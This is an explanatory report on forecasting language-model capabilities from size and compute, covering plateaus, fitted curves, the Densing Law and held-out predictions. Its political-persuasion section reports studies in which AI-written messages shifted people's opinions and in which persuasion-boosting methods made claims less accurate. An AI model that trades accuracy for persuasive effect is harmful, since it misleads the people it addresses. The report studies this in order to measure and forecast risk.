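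This check is stricter on curves that are too low than on curves that are too high. A curve that is far too high has 100 percent of models under it, which is only 2 points off target. A flat line that ignored compute missed by 3.6 points on average, against 2.2 for the sigmoid. The check can still detect breakthroughs, which are what matter for judging a plateau. But each comparison covers only one step of about three months, and gains too small to show up in one step could still add up over several years.

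Zhang and colleagues also compared base models with their best post-trained variants, which keeps size and pre-training constant. At every level of compute, the gains were largest on IFEval and MATH Level 5 and much smaller on the other four tests. A plateau in math scores is therefore weak evidence of a capacity limit if nobody has tried good post-training. On MMLU-Pro, one of the other four, most improvement at fixed size probably has to come from pre-training.

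Post-training can also reveal an effect of size that doesn't appear in base models. On MuSR, larger base models did no better than smaller ones, but larger post-trained models clearly reached higher scores than smaller ones.

### Models with 13 billion parameters, early and late

A second analysis uses parameter count instead of compute. Zhang and colleagues modelled the log-odds of the 98th-percentile score as a function of log size and release date, and allowed the effect of size to differ in the later period. The table gives their estimates for the earliest and latest dates in the data.

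| | MATH Level 5 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated top score at 13 billion parameters, earliest | 3% | 15% |
| Estimated top score at 13 billion parameters, latest | 94% | 52% |
| Effect of size on log-odds, earliest | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Effect of size on log-odds, latest | 0.76 | 0.47 |

The early score of 3 percent in mathematics was clearly not the limit for 13 billion parameters. The MMLU-Pro score also rose by 37 points, from 15 to 52 percent. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so 15 percent is close to guessing, and the rise rules out a hard limit near that score. Whether 52 percent is close to a limit is unknown. Zhang and colleagues conclude that knowledge "remains scale-limited in current practice", which applies to the training that developers have used so far.

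The paper's two statements about progress in mathematics are compatible because one is about parameters and the other is about compute. The estimate for 13 billion parameters rises by 91 points, while the researchers write that the MATH Level 5 curve has advanced mainly at high compute, with little sign of improvement at low compute. Compute depends on training tokens as well as parameters, so a small model trained on a great deal of text counts as a high-compute model. Training Qwen3-14B on 36 trillion tokens took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. Training Chinchilla, which has five times the parameters, on only 1.4 trillion tokens took 5.9 × 10²³.

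The periods also differ. The 13-billion estimates cover the whole dataset, while the remark about high compute compares models from the leaderboard's last months with others from that time and later. At fixed size, mathematics scores rose at first, then tended to stabilise in the leaderboard's later periods.

Both findings can therefore be true. Small models did improve enormously at mathematics, but much of the improvement may have required far more training compute, not just a better recipe. The improvement is still evidence against a hard limit of size as the explanation for a flat curve, but fixing the curve could take as much compute as training a larger model.

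The size effects complicate the authors' contrast between mathematics and knowledge. By the latest date, size has a larger effect on mathematics (0.76) than on MMLU-Pro (0.47). If the logarithm of size is the natural one, a tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 5.8 in mathematics and 3.0 on MMLU-Pro. The model then gives these top scores:

| Parameters (billions) | MATH Level 5 (percent) | MMLU-Pro (percent) |
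|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 73 | 27 |
| 13 | 94 | 52 |
| 130 | 99 | 76 |

Above 13 billion parameters, mathematics scores rise by only 5 points, because they are already near the test's maximum. Below that size they rise by 21, nearly as much as MMLU-Pro's 25. These estimates fit the simpler explanation that training brought mathematics scores close to that maximum. They don't support the idea that size still matters for knowledge but no longer for mathematics. Larger models might well keep a clear lead on harder problems. The effect of size also grew over time on both tests, so better training made extra parameters more useful.

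These are fitted values from an observational collection, and Zhang and colleagues warn against reading their comparisons by size as a controlled scaling law. Leaked test questions could account for some of the rise in mathematics scores. The researchers looked for leaks by comparing 90 models' scores on AIME 2025 with their scores on MATH-500. Models released after the competition did slightly better on it than their MATH-500 scores predicted, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). Because all 90 models are newer than MATH-500, the comparison can't show whether problems from MATH itself had leaked.

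### Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on the same questions

Comparing two generations of one family leaves fewer differences between the models. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced KINA, a set of 899 questions from 261 subfields, ranging from engineering to law. Each question lists several statements and offers ten combinations of them, one of which is right, so guessing scores 10 percent. To make the test hard, the researchers kept only questions that at least three of five leading models had got wrong.

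Among dense models, Qwen3 gains 7.6 points per tenfold increase in parameters and Qwen3.5 gains 14.8. The table shows where the difference arises. The middle column gives the estimated score of a Qwen3 model of the same size, interpolated linearly between the published Qwen3 scores on a logarithmic size axis.

| Qwen3.5 size (billions of parameters) | Qwen3 at the same size (percent) | Qwen3.5 (percent) | Gain (points) |
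|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 18.9 | 20.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 21.5 | 28.5 | 7.0 |
| 9 | 23.1 | 30.1 | 7.0 |
| 27 | 27.1 | 39.4 | 12.2 |

Qwen3's score nearly plateaus at the largest sizes, rising only from 26.0 percent at 14 billion parameters to 27.4 percent at 32 billion. Qwen3.5 scores 12 points higher than the 32-billion model with slightly fewer parameters. It also beats the original Qwen3 model with 235 billion total parameters, which scores 29.4 percent. The flattening in Qwen3 was therefore not caused by a limit on what models of that size can achieve.

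The new generation made almost no difference at the two smallest sizes. Jin and colleagues report that gaps below about 2 points can't be told apart from chance on this test. A capacity limit could explain this result, but so could a floor effect, because the scores are not far above guessing.

All-or-nothing scoring could also make the slope steeper. Suppose a question has six statements, and a model must judge all six correctly to get credit. If it has the same chance of judging each one correctly, raising that chance from 70 to 75 percent raises the score from 12 to 18 percent. Raising it from 80 to 85 percent raises the score from 26 to 38 percent, about twice the gain. This is a rough guide because real models can also eliminate options, but some of the increase from 7.6 to 14.8 may come from the scoring.

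Jin and colleagues suggest that better pre-training data and methods contributed to the steeper slope, but they don't rule out differences in post-training. Post-training differences seem to matter within Qwen3, where a later 4-billion-parameter version trained to reason in writing scores 24.8 percent, compared with 21.5 percent for the original. In either case, a generation's slope depends on its training as well as its model sizes.

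Although KINA has "knowledge" in its name, it tests the central ideas of each subject and requires models to weigh several statements together. Its large gains from better training are therefore compatible with Li's results, which showed no significant gain on rare facts at fixed size.

### The Densing Law

Some researchers summarise progress at fixed size in a single number. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

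density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a model from a reference family would need to reach the same score. Density is the effective count divided by the actual count, so a 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

To build the reference family, Xiao and colleagues trained small models with 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters and fitted a formula for their loss on the test answers. They then used larger, well-trained models to fit a sigmoid from loss to score. Inverting the sigmoid converts any score into a loss, and inverting the formula converts that loss into the size of a reference model, assuming it was trained on 1 trillion tokens.

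Xiao and colleagues calculated the densities of 29 open base models, using five tests of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1, while Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. The highest density at each date doubled about every 95 days, a trend they call the Densing Law. In one of their examples, a 2.4-billion-parameter model matched Mistral 7B four months after Mistral 7B was released.

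Much of this growth comes from longer training. The reference models see 1 trillion tokens by definition, so a model trained on more text counts as equivalent to a larger one. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as one with about 80 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion. Its density would be about 10 without any improvement in design or data quality. Xiao and colleagues likewise attribute most of the rise to more and better data. The rise is useful to someone who wants a small model, but it doesn't mean that each parameter is used ever more efficiently.

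Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the growth rate depends on the tests and the reference models. These choices matter because dividing by a flat slope produces enormous effective sizes. If the dense Qwen3 models served as the reference on KINA, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model would have an effective size of about 1.1 trillion parameters and a density of 40, while the 0.8-billion-parameter model from the same generation would have a density of 1.3. On Li's rare facts, density would hardly have changed in almost three years, so no single growth rate applies to all abilities.

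Leaked test material can also inflate density. Xiao and colleagues note that many developers now include question-and-answer data in pre-training and that some of it may resemble the tests, but they leave the problem to later work. Scores on their tests are also approaching the maximum, and near the top of a sigmoid a few extra points translate into a very large effective size. The Densing Law suggests that plateaus measured on popular tests may not last long, but it can't show whether a particular plateau will end.

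### Reasoning and truthfulness

Changes in training may also affect whether two abilities improve together. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared 63 base models from 16 families on two benchmarks. In HellaSwag, which Amin treats as a measure of reasoning, a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. In small models, higher HellaSwag scores often come with lower TruthfulQA scores, perhaps because a model that predicts text better also repeats popular errors more faithfully.

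Amin measures the relationship by dividing the change on TruthfulQA by the change on HellaSwag between neighbouring sizes. A negative result means that the two abilities conflict. The size at which the sign turns positive varies widely:

| Family | Size at which the conflict ends (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|
| OPT | 0.12 |
| Cerebras-GPT and GPT-Neo | 1.3 |
| BLOOM | 1.7 |
| Pythia | 3.5 (95% interval 2.9 to 13.4) |
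| Falcon | 7 |
| Phi and Qwen3 | No conflict at any size tested |

If these estimates are right, size alone doesn't determine whether truthfulness improves. Amin credits careful selection of training data for the absence of conflict in Phi and Qwen3, and also points to width and design. The comparison can't separate these causes, because the families differ in all of them.

The individual crossover sizes are uncertain. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and a small chance difference between two sizes can flip the sign. Pythia's interval extends beyond its largest, 12-billion-parameter model, so the conflict may never end within that family. The correlation between the two tests across all eight Pythia sizes is −0.989, which makes a reversal among the largest models unlikely. OPT's overall correlation is also negative, at −0.43, even though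 its conflict is estimated to end at its smallest model.

Coupling is the similarity between a model's internal vectors for reasoning prompts and for truthfulness prompts. Amin reports that it rose from 0.025 in Qwen2.5 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.830 in Qwen3 at 1.7 billion. Coupling is not a test score, and the increase doesn't establish that Qwen3 gives more truthful answers.

Amin's evidence about width has a similar weakness. Dividing both scores by the model's width turns the negative correlations positive in five families. But if both scores stayed roughly constant while width doubled, both quotients would roughly halve, so they would move together however the scores themselves were related. Amin acknowledges that the division can create such a correlation. The study still gives a reason to doubt that small models must trade reasoning against truthfulness, but estimating the crossover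 size reliably would require repeated training runs and larger tests.

### Political persuasion

Standard tests share formats and often leak into training data, so it helps to check the same question on an ability that researchers measure by its effect on people. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used 24 models to write 720 short messages on ten US political issues. They gave every open base model the same fine-tuning, which isolates size better than most comparisons do. Almost 26,000 American adults then stated their opinions, either after reading a message or, in the control group, without reading anything.

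A message from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in parameters added 2.9 points, or 1.26 points per one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of size. The study later appeared under the title *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. The returns diminish per added parameter, but the fitted line is straight on a logarithmic size axis, and adding curvature didn't significantly improve the fit.

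The researchers nevertheless expected a ceiling soon, because the best models already had perfect scores for writing messages that were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Larger models met these criteria more reliably, and once the analysis adjusted for the scores, size no longer had a significant effect. This could plausibly explain a plateau without a capacity limit, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. They also hadn't trained any model to persuade, so the ceiling applied only to ordinary post-training.

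Their next study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), changed the post-training. It had 19 models converse with almost 77,000 British adults about 707 issues. A tenfold increase in training compute added 1.6 points of persuasion, while two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. Matching that difference through compute alone would take about 160 times as much. OpenAI hasn't published either version's size, but the newer one was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which the researchers estimate used over five times the compute.

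Among models with identical post-training, persuasion rose by 1.8 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the 95 percent interval excluded zero. Among models with their developers' own post-training, the increase was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Someone who compared only the second group could easily have concluded that persuasion had reached a plateau, because the differences in training added enough scatter to hide a gain of 1.8 points.

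The same researchers tried to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model more persuasive. They trained another model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then had it choose the best of at least 12 replies from Llama at each turn. This raised the effect on opinion from about 6 points to 9, matching one of the GPT-4o versions. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg describes this as evidence that very small models can be fine-tuned to match massive ones.

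That description goes too far, because the model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o. The experiment shows that the small model can produce persuasive replies among a dozen attempts, but not that it can recognise them. Fine-tuning the Llama models directly on 9,000 successful conversations was a purer test at fixed size, and it added only 0.3 points on average, which was not significant. A capacity limit on choosing a good reply therefore remains possible, though other fine-tuning might work better.

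Telling models to fill their arguments with facts and evidence raised the average persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, without changing the parameters or adding a second model. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, and a score for persuasion alone would not measure that loss of accuracy.

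## Predicting what the next larger model will do

A forecast for a larger model extends a curve beyond the sizes anyone has tested, and several curves can fit the existing scores about equally well. To see how much the choice of curve matters, a forecaster can set aside the largest existing model, predict its score from the smaller ones, and compare the prediction with the real score.

### Holding out the largest model

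Qwen3's BeyondBench scores suit this test if the fit includes only the six dense models from the original release. These were trained on the same amount of text, though all but the 32-billion-parameter model went through distillation.

The least-squares straight line through the five scores from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters is

score = 37.3 + 27.1 × log₁₀ N

with the score in percent and N in billions of parameters. It predicts 78.1 percent at 32 billion, but Srivastava and colleagues measured 68.1. Leaving out the 4-billion model, which scores well above the line, lowers the prediction only to 76.5.

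This error was partly foreseeable from the smaller models' scores. They lie below the line at 0.6 billion parameters, above it at 1.7 and 4 billion, and below it again at 8 and 14 billion, as they would if the gains were shrinking. The 90 percent prediction interval is also very wide, from 65 to 91 percent. It includes the measured score, so the main mistake would be reporting the 78 percent prediction without the interval.

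A sigmoid like the one Zhang and colleagues used can represent shrinking gains. If the curve starts at zero and its upper limit is left free, the best fit to the same five scores has an upper limit of about 68.5 percent and predicts 66.9, only 1.2 points too low. This success is partly luck, because five scores barely determine the curve's upper limit, position and steepness. A sigmoid with an upper limit of 75 percent comes within about 3 points of every score but predicts 71.

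The table shows the same test on Qwen2.5, using its six smaller sizes to predict the score at 72 billion parameters. A straight line in log-odds is the same as a sigmoid with its upper limit fixed at 100 percent.

| Forecasting method | Qwen3, 32 billion (percent) | Qwen2.5, 72 billion (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through all smaller sizes | 78.1 | 56.6 |
| Straight line in log-odds | 76.3 | 62.2 |
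| Straight line through the three nearest sizes | 70.1 | 54.4 |
| Sigmoid with a free upper limit | 66.9 | 52 |
| Same score as the next smaller model | 66.3 | 48.1 |
| Measured score | 68.1 | 53.4 |

The free sigmoid and the line through the three nearest sizes both came within 2 points in both families. The log-odds line was more than 8 points too high in each. For Qwen3, assuming no gain would have worked better than the line through all the sizes. Two tests on models from one developer can't establish which curve is best in general, but they give a rough idea of how large the errors can be.

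### From the test to a forecast

Adding the held-out model back to the data after the test gives six sizes to forecast from. Suppose Alibaba trained a dense Qwen3 model with 100 billion parameters in the same way as the others. The refitted free sigmoid predicts a score of 69 percent, the line through the three nearest sizes 75 percent, the log-odds line 81 percent and the line through all the sizes 84 percent. A reasonable forecast is 69 to 75 percent, the range of the two methods that did well in both tests, with a smaller chance of a score in the low 80s.

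This range applies only if the training stays the same. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the BeyondBench score rose from 41 to 66 percent at 14 billion parameters and from 48 to 68 percent at 32 billion. A straight line fitted to the scores of all seven Qwen2.5 sizes reaches 66 percent only at about 250 billion parameters. Much of the improvement probably comes from written reasoning, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averages about 5,100 tokens per answer, compared with about 600 for its predecessor.

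A change of recipe can therefore move the score by 20 points or more, which is more than the spread between the four curves at 100 billion parameters. A useful forecast has to specify the generation, the kind of post-training, and whether the model may reason in writing. If any of these changes, the developer can train one small model with the new recipe and measure how far its score moves. Adding that shift to the old curve gives a better guess than the old curve alone, although the shift may differ at larger sizes, as it did on KINA.

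### A plateau before another rise

The free sigmoid's formula makes it level off, but the same early scores could also come from a curve that plateaus and then rises again. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) describes how this could happen.

In one theory, a model learns concepts from texts and acquires skills from concepts. The number of concepts it can learn is proportional to its parameter count. Skills come in levels, and an advanced skill requires certain skills from the level below and at least one relevant concept. Two skills on the same level become linked when enough different pairs of concepts connect them in the training texts. A model can combine two skills if a chain of links joins them, even if it has never seen the two together.

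Random graph theory then gives the share γ of a level's skills that belong to one large connected group:

γ = 1 − e^(−cγ)

where c is the average number of links per skill. If c is at most 1, the only solution is γ = 0. If c is 1.5, the group contains 58 percent of the skills, and at 2 and 3 it contains 80 and 94 percent. A task that needs m skills from this level succeeds with a probability of at least γᵐ. For four skills, that is 12, 40 and 78 percent, so success rises steeply once c passes 1.

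Most tests draw on several levels, so the score averages many such rises. The average climbs smoothly if the levels are spread around a single centre. If they form separate clusters, it stalls while the model can handle one cluster but not yet the next.

Nayak and Varshney illustrate this with a test that draws on 100 levels. Two fifths of the tasks cluster around level 20, two fifths around level 60 and one fifth around level 95. The table shows a simplified version, in which a model solves every task up to the highest level it has mastered and none above it.

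| Highest level mastered | Score (percent) |
|---|---|
| 15 | 5 |
| 20 | 22 |
| 25 | 37 |
| 30 | 40 |
| 35 | 40 |
| 50 | 41 |
| 60 | 62 |
| 70 | 79 |
| 80 | 80 |
| 90 | 81 |
| 100 | 100 |

Suppose the five models in a family reach levels 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35. A sigmoid with an upper limit of 40 percent fits all five scores to within one percentage point and predicts 40 percent for every larger model. But a model that reached level 70 would score 79 percent on this test. If the other three fifths of the tasks were impossible, the first five scores would be exactly the same and the sigmoid's forecast would be right, so we cannot distinguish the two cases by fitting a curve to these scores alone.

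Nayak and Varshney conclude that a plateau means another rise is possible. Their example supports only that possibility, because they chose the clusters to produce plateaus rather than measuring them in a real test. Their theory also assumes that training data grows with the model, whereas the Qwen3 models were all trained on the same amount. The theory therefore cannot be used to calculate the size at which a particular plateau would end.

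More detailed scores can help predict the next model's performance. If a test has a group of easy tasks and a group of hard ones with little in between, scores will probably plateau after models master the easy tasks. If larger models still fail the hard tasks but assign increasing probability to the correct answers, another rise in scores becomes more plausible.

### Limits set by the task

Some plateaus persist at any model size because the prompt doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer. For example, no model can correctly predict a fair coin toss more than half the time. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) expresses such limits as the share of the uncertainty about the correct output that the input can remove. The share is 100 percent for arithmetic. It is lower for a question about a company's unpublished plans, but adding a document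 that describes the plans to the prompt could raise it. For creative writing, part of the uncertainty is a matter of taste, which no document can remove.

BeyondBench is like arithmetic in that each prompt contains the whole problem and a program checks the answer. The sigmoid's limit of 68.5 percent therefore can't come from the test, and indeed OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scores 76.0 percent. If Qwen3 levels off near 68.5 percent, the cause must be the models, their training or the length of their answers.

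Majumdar also compared the best published scores on different kinds of tests. On tests where the top models scored nearly the same, their mathematics scores were close to the maximum, but most of their writing scores were well below it. A permanent limit on writing could explain this, but so could inconsistent grading. A forecaster can check for inconsistent grading by having several people answer or grade the same items, because a model can't be expected to agree with them more than they agree with one another.

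### How often scores are predictable

Most test scores don't follow a regular trend. Of the 46 tasks in Lourie and colleagues' set, 18 (39 percent) were predictable. The patterns in the other 28 included declines, sudden jumps and curves with no clear direction. Small changes in the experimental setup could also turn one pattern into another. A forecaster who has seen only the smaller models can't assume that a test is predictable, which is another reason to hold out a model first.

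Multiple-choice scores are especially hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 35 percent and the three wrong answers 40, 15 and 10 percent, so it picks a wrong answer. A larger model that also gives the right answer 35 percent, but gives the wrong ones 25, 20 and 20, gets the question right. A third model might raise the right answer to 45 percent but also raise one wrong answer to 50, and still get the question wrong.

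In many families, the loss on the right answer falls steadily as models grow, but it doesn't show how a model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. Predicting a multiple-choice score would require a forecast for every wrong option on every question. Averaging over many questions removes some of the irregularity in the score, but not if larger models tend to put more probability on the same wrong options.

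Pooling many families gives a forecaster more models to fit. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 public models and condensed their scores on standard tests into a few measures of general capability. Within each family, these measures rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed mainly in how much capability they gained from the same compute. Sigmoids fitted to weaker models then predicted how stronger ones would do on harder tests, including GPT-4's performance on multi-step agent tasks.

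These successes can't be compared with the 39 percent as a success rate, because the researchers chose which abilities to predict. The method is also better at predicting results on a test that is hard to run from results on easier ones than at predicting the performance of a model that doesn't exist yet. For a new family, you can't tell from the parameter count how efficiently the developer will turn compute into capability.

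### Tests that require written answers

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied problems that a model must solve in writing. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including snapshots from different points in training, and tested them on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH. The score was pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. They fitted

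−ln(pass-at-k) = E + A / Cᵃ

where C is training compute and E sets the upper limit on the score. They then predicted the largest, fully trained Pythia model from cheaper ones.

On GSM8K with 1 or 100 attempts, the forecasts became reliable once the fit included models with at least a hundredth of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts, the fit needed models with about a thirtieth of the target's compute. Forecasts from smaller models alone were less accurate, and their fitted constants were unstable. At best, the error for 1 or 100 attempts was about 10 percent of −ln(pass-at-k). If the true score is 2 percent, an error of that size puts the forecast between about 1.3 and 3 percent.

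A hundredfold gap in compute is a hundredfold gap in parameters if every model sees the same number of tokens, but only a tenfold gap if tokens grow in proportion to parameters. Even a prediction from a model close to the target can be wrong if the curve has the wrong shape. Qwen3's 14- and 32-billion-parameter models differ by a factor of 2.3 in both parameters and compute, and the straight line still missed by 10 points.

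The fitted upper limits are not very reliable. For single attempts on GSM8K, E is about 2, which implies that Pythia could never exceed about 14 percent with any amount of compute. A second formula, with separate terms for parameters and tokens, gives 3.9 for the same quantity, which implies a limit of 2 percent. Both formulas predicted the largest model's performance about equally well. Qwen3's dense base models score up to 93 percent on GSM8K, so neither limit applies to the test itself or to transformers in general.

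The limit, E, also depends on the number of attempts. It falls to about zero by 100 attempts in the compute formula and by about 300 in the other formula, so the predicted plateau disappears. A model that seems to have stopped improving when it gets one attempt may keep improving when it gets hundreds.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting scores from the probability a model assigns to a written reference solution. The constants in this fit were stable over a 100,000-fold range of compute, but the forecasts were no more accurate overall than the others. The method also requires the target model's probability for the reference solution, which a forecaster must estimate separately if the model doesn't exist yet.

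All these results come from one weak family. The researchers also excluded snapshots that earlier work had identified as abnormal because of extreme overtraining, and Godey and colleagues had found a late decline in snapshots of this kind. The success rate therefore doesn't cover families whose small models get worse late in training.

### When the method changes along with the size

Developers change much more than the parameter count between generations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that much of the recent gain in AI capabilities came from better algorithms and not only from more compute, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

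A curve fitted to one generation of models predicts how a larger model from that generation will score. Predicting the next release also requires an estimate of the effect of changes in method. When methods are improving, a forecast based on size alone will usually be too low.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure the second part. They combined model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, used the combinations to train small models with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data had the same effect as 12 times the compute, and newer designs had the same effect as 3.7 times. The gains were mostly independent, so together they were worth roughly 44 times the compute. Patel and Han warn that better data may matter less for larger models, which have more capacity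 for text of mixed quality.

Some methods instead help more as models grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a mixture-of-experts design helps as much as multiplying compute by 1.1 in a small training run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Developers who test such a method only on small models will underestimate how much it helps the next larger one.

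Reinforcement learning can also make pre-training loss an unreliable guide to ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that this loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A news report on the post, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives two comparisons based on OpenAI's published losses and Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same pre-training loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than the reasoning model o3, but GPT-4.5 scores 137 and o3 scores 149. Predicting loss from size and then ability from loss would wrongly rank GPT-4.5 above o3.

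Trends over time can change just as abruptly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the best scores on its capability index rose by 14 points per year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points per year for non-reasoning models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined OpenAI's losses on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that. A line fitted to the first four years would have missed most of the later improvement. These trends combine changes in size, data and method, so they can't show how performance changes with parameter count alone.

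### When the training text runs out

A larger model may also have to train on the same text repeatedly, which can make it worse. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 to 398 million parameters on small fixed datasets, usually for 2 to 64 passes. The formula they build on includes an overfitting penalty that grows with model size and the number of passes. Under an earlier recipe with fixed training settings, the best loss on 100 million tokens was 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations, and using more compute made the loss worse.

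The training settings were part of the problem. Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero during training, which limits overfitting. Baron and colleagues found that its best value grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.4 and the number of passes over the data to the power 0.66, so going from 4 passes to 32 calls for about four times as much. If a developer kept weight decay constant across a family, performance could stop improving with size even though the larger models would do better with more weight decay.

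They also used an ensemble, averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. With both changes, the loss fell to 3.27 at 10¹⁹ operations and below 3.20 at 10²⁰, and it kept falling as compute increased. At first, the best use of extra compute was larger models and more passes. Later, the best size for each model levelled off, and the extra compute went into adding models to the ensemble.

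In a forecast, "more parameters" can mean a larger model or more models. The post *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates to 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ operations, and arrives at about 7,000 times the parameters that the Chinchilla rule recommends. That figure is the total across all the models in an ensemble. Ten models of 10 billion parameters don't behave like one model of 100 billion, because a larger single model overfits more while averaging several models usually reduces overfitting. A curve fitted to single models therefore can't predict how the ensemble will perform.

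The extrapolation is also very large, since the largest dataset in the experiments had 400 million tokens. By the paper's rule of thumb, an ensemble becomes worthwhile on 5 trillion tokens only above roughly 2 × 10²⁸ operations, about 500 times the compute of the largest Llama 3 model. For now, it is more useful to check how many passes each model size made over its training data. If the next model needs many more passes than the last, its developer has to retune the training settings before the old curve can apply.

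### Forecasting dangerous abilities

Underestimating a dangerous ability, such as helping someone break into computer systems, does more harm than overestimating it. The free sigmoid's forecasts were slightly too low for both Qwen families, and it would miss a second rise, so a plateau among smaller models is weak evidence that the next model will be safe. It makes sense to plan for the top of the forecast range and to test the new model before release, with the tools and written reasoning that a user could give it.

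The risk of a successful attack also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts succeed at least once 63 percent of the time. Real attempts are less independent, but an attacker who can recognise a success and discard the failures doesn't need a reliable model. A forecast based on single attempts could show a plateau while the risk from repeated attempts keeps growing.

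Loss can give a broader warning about a larger model, but it doesn't show which danger to expect. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers use loss as a shared measure of progress. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities when the company's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes this passage and points out that losses per token aren't comparable between developers. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Measuring loss per character on the same text would remove that difference but still leave out what reinforcement learning adds.

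A limit on training compute has a similar gap. For a dense model trained on 36 trillion tokens, 10²⁶ operations corresponds to about 460 billion parameters and 10²⁵ to about 46 billion. Qwen3-32B falls below both limits. IT之家 reports that Anthropic once supported the higher limit as a starting point for regulation but has recommended the lower one since June 2026, because capable models can fall below 10²⁶. As methods improve, models below either limit can become more dangerous, so regulators who use such a limit also need to test what smaller models can do.
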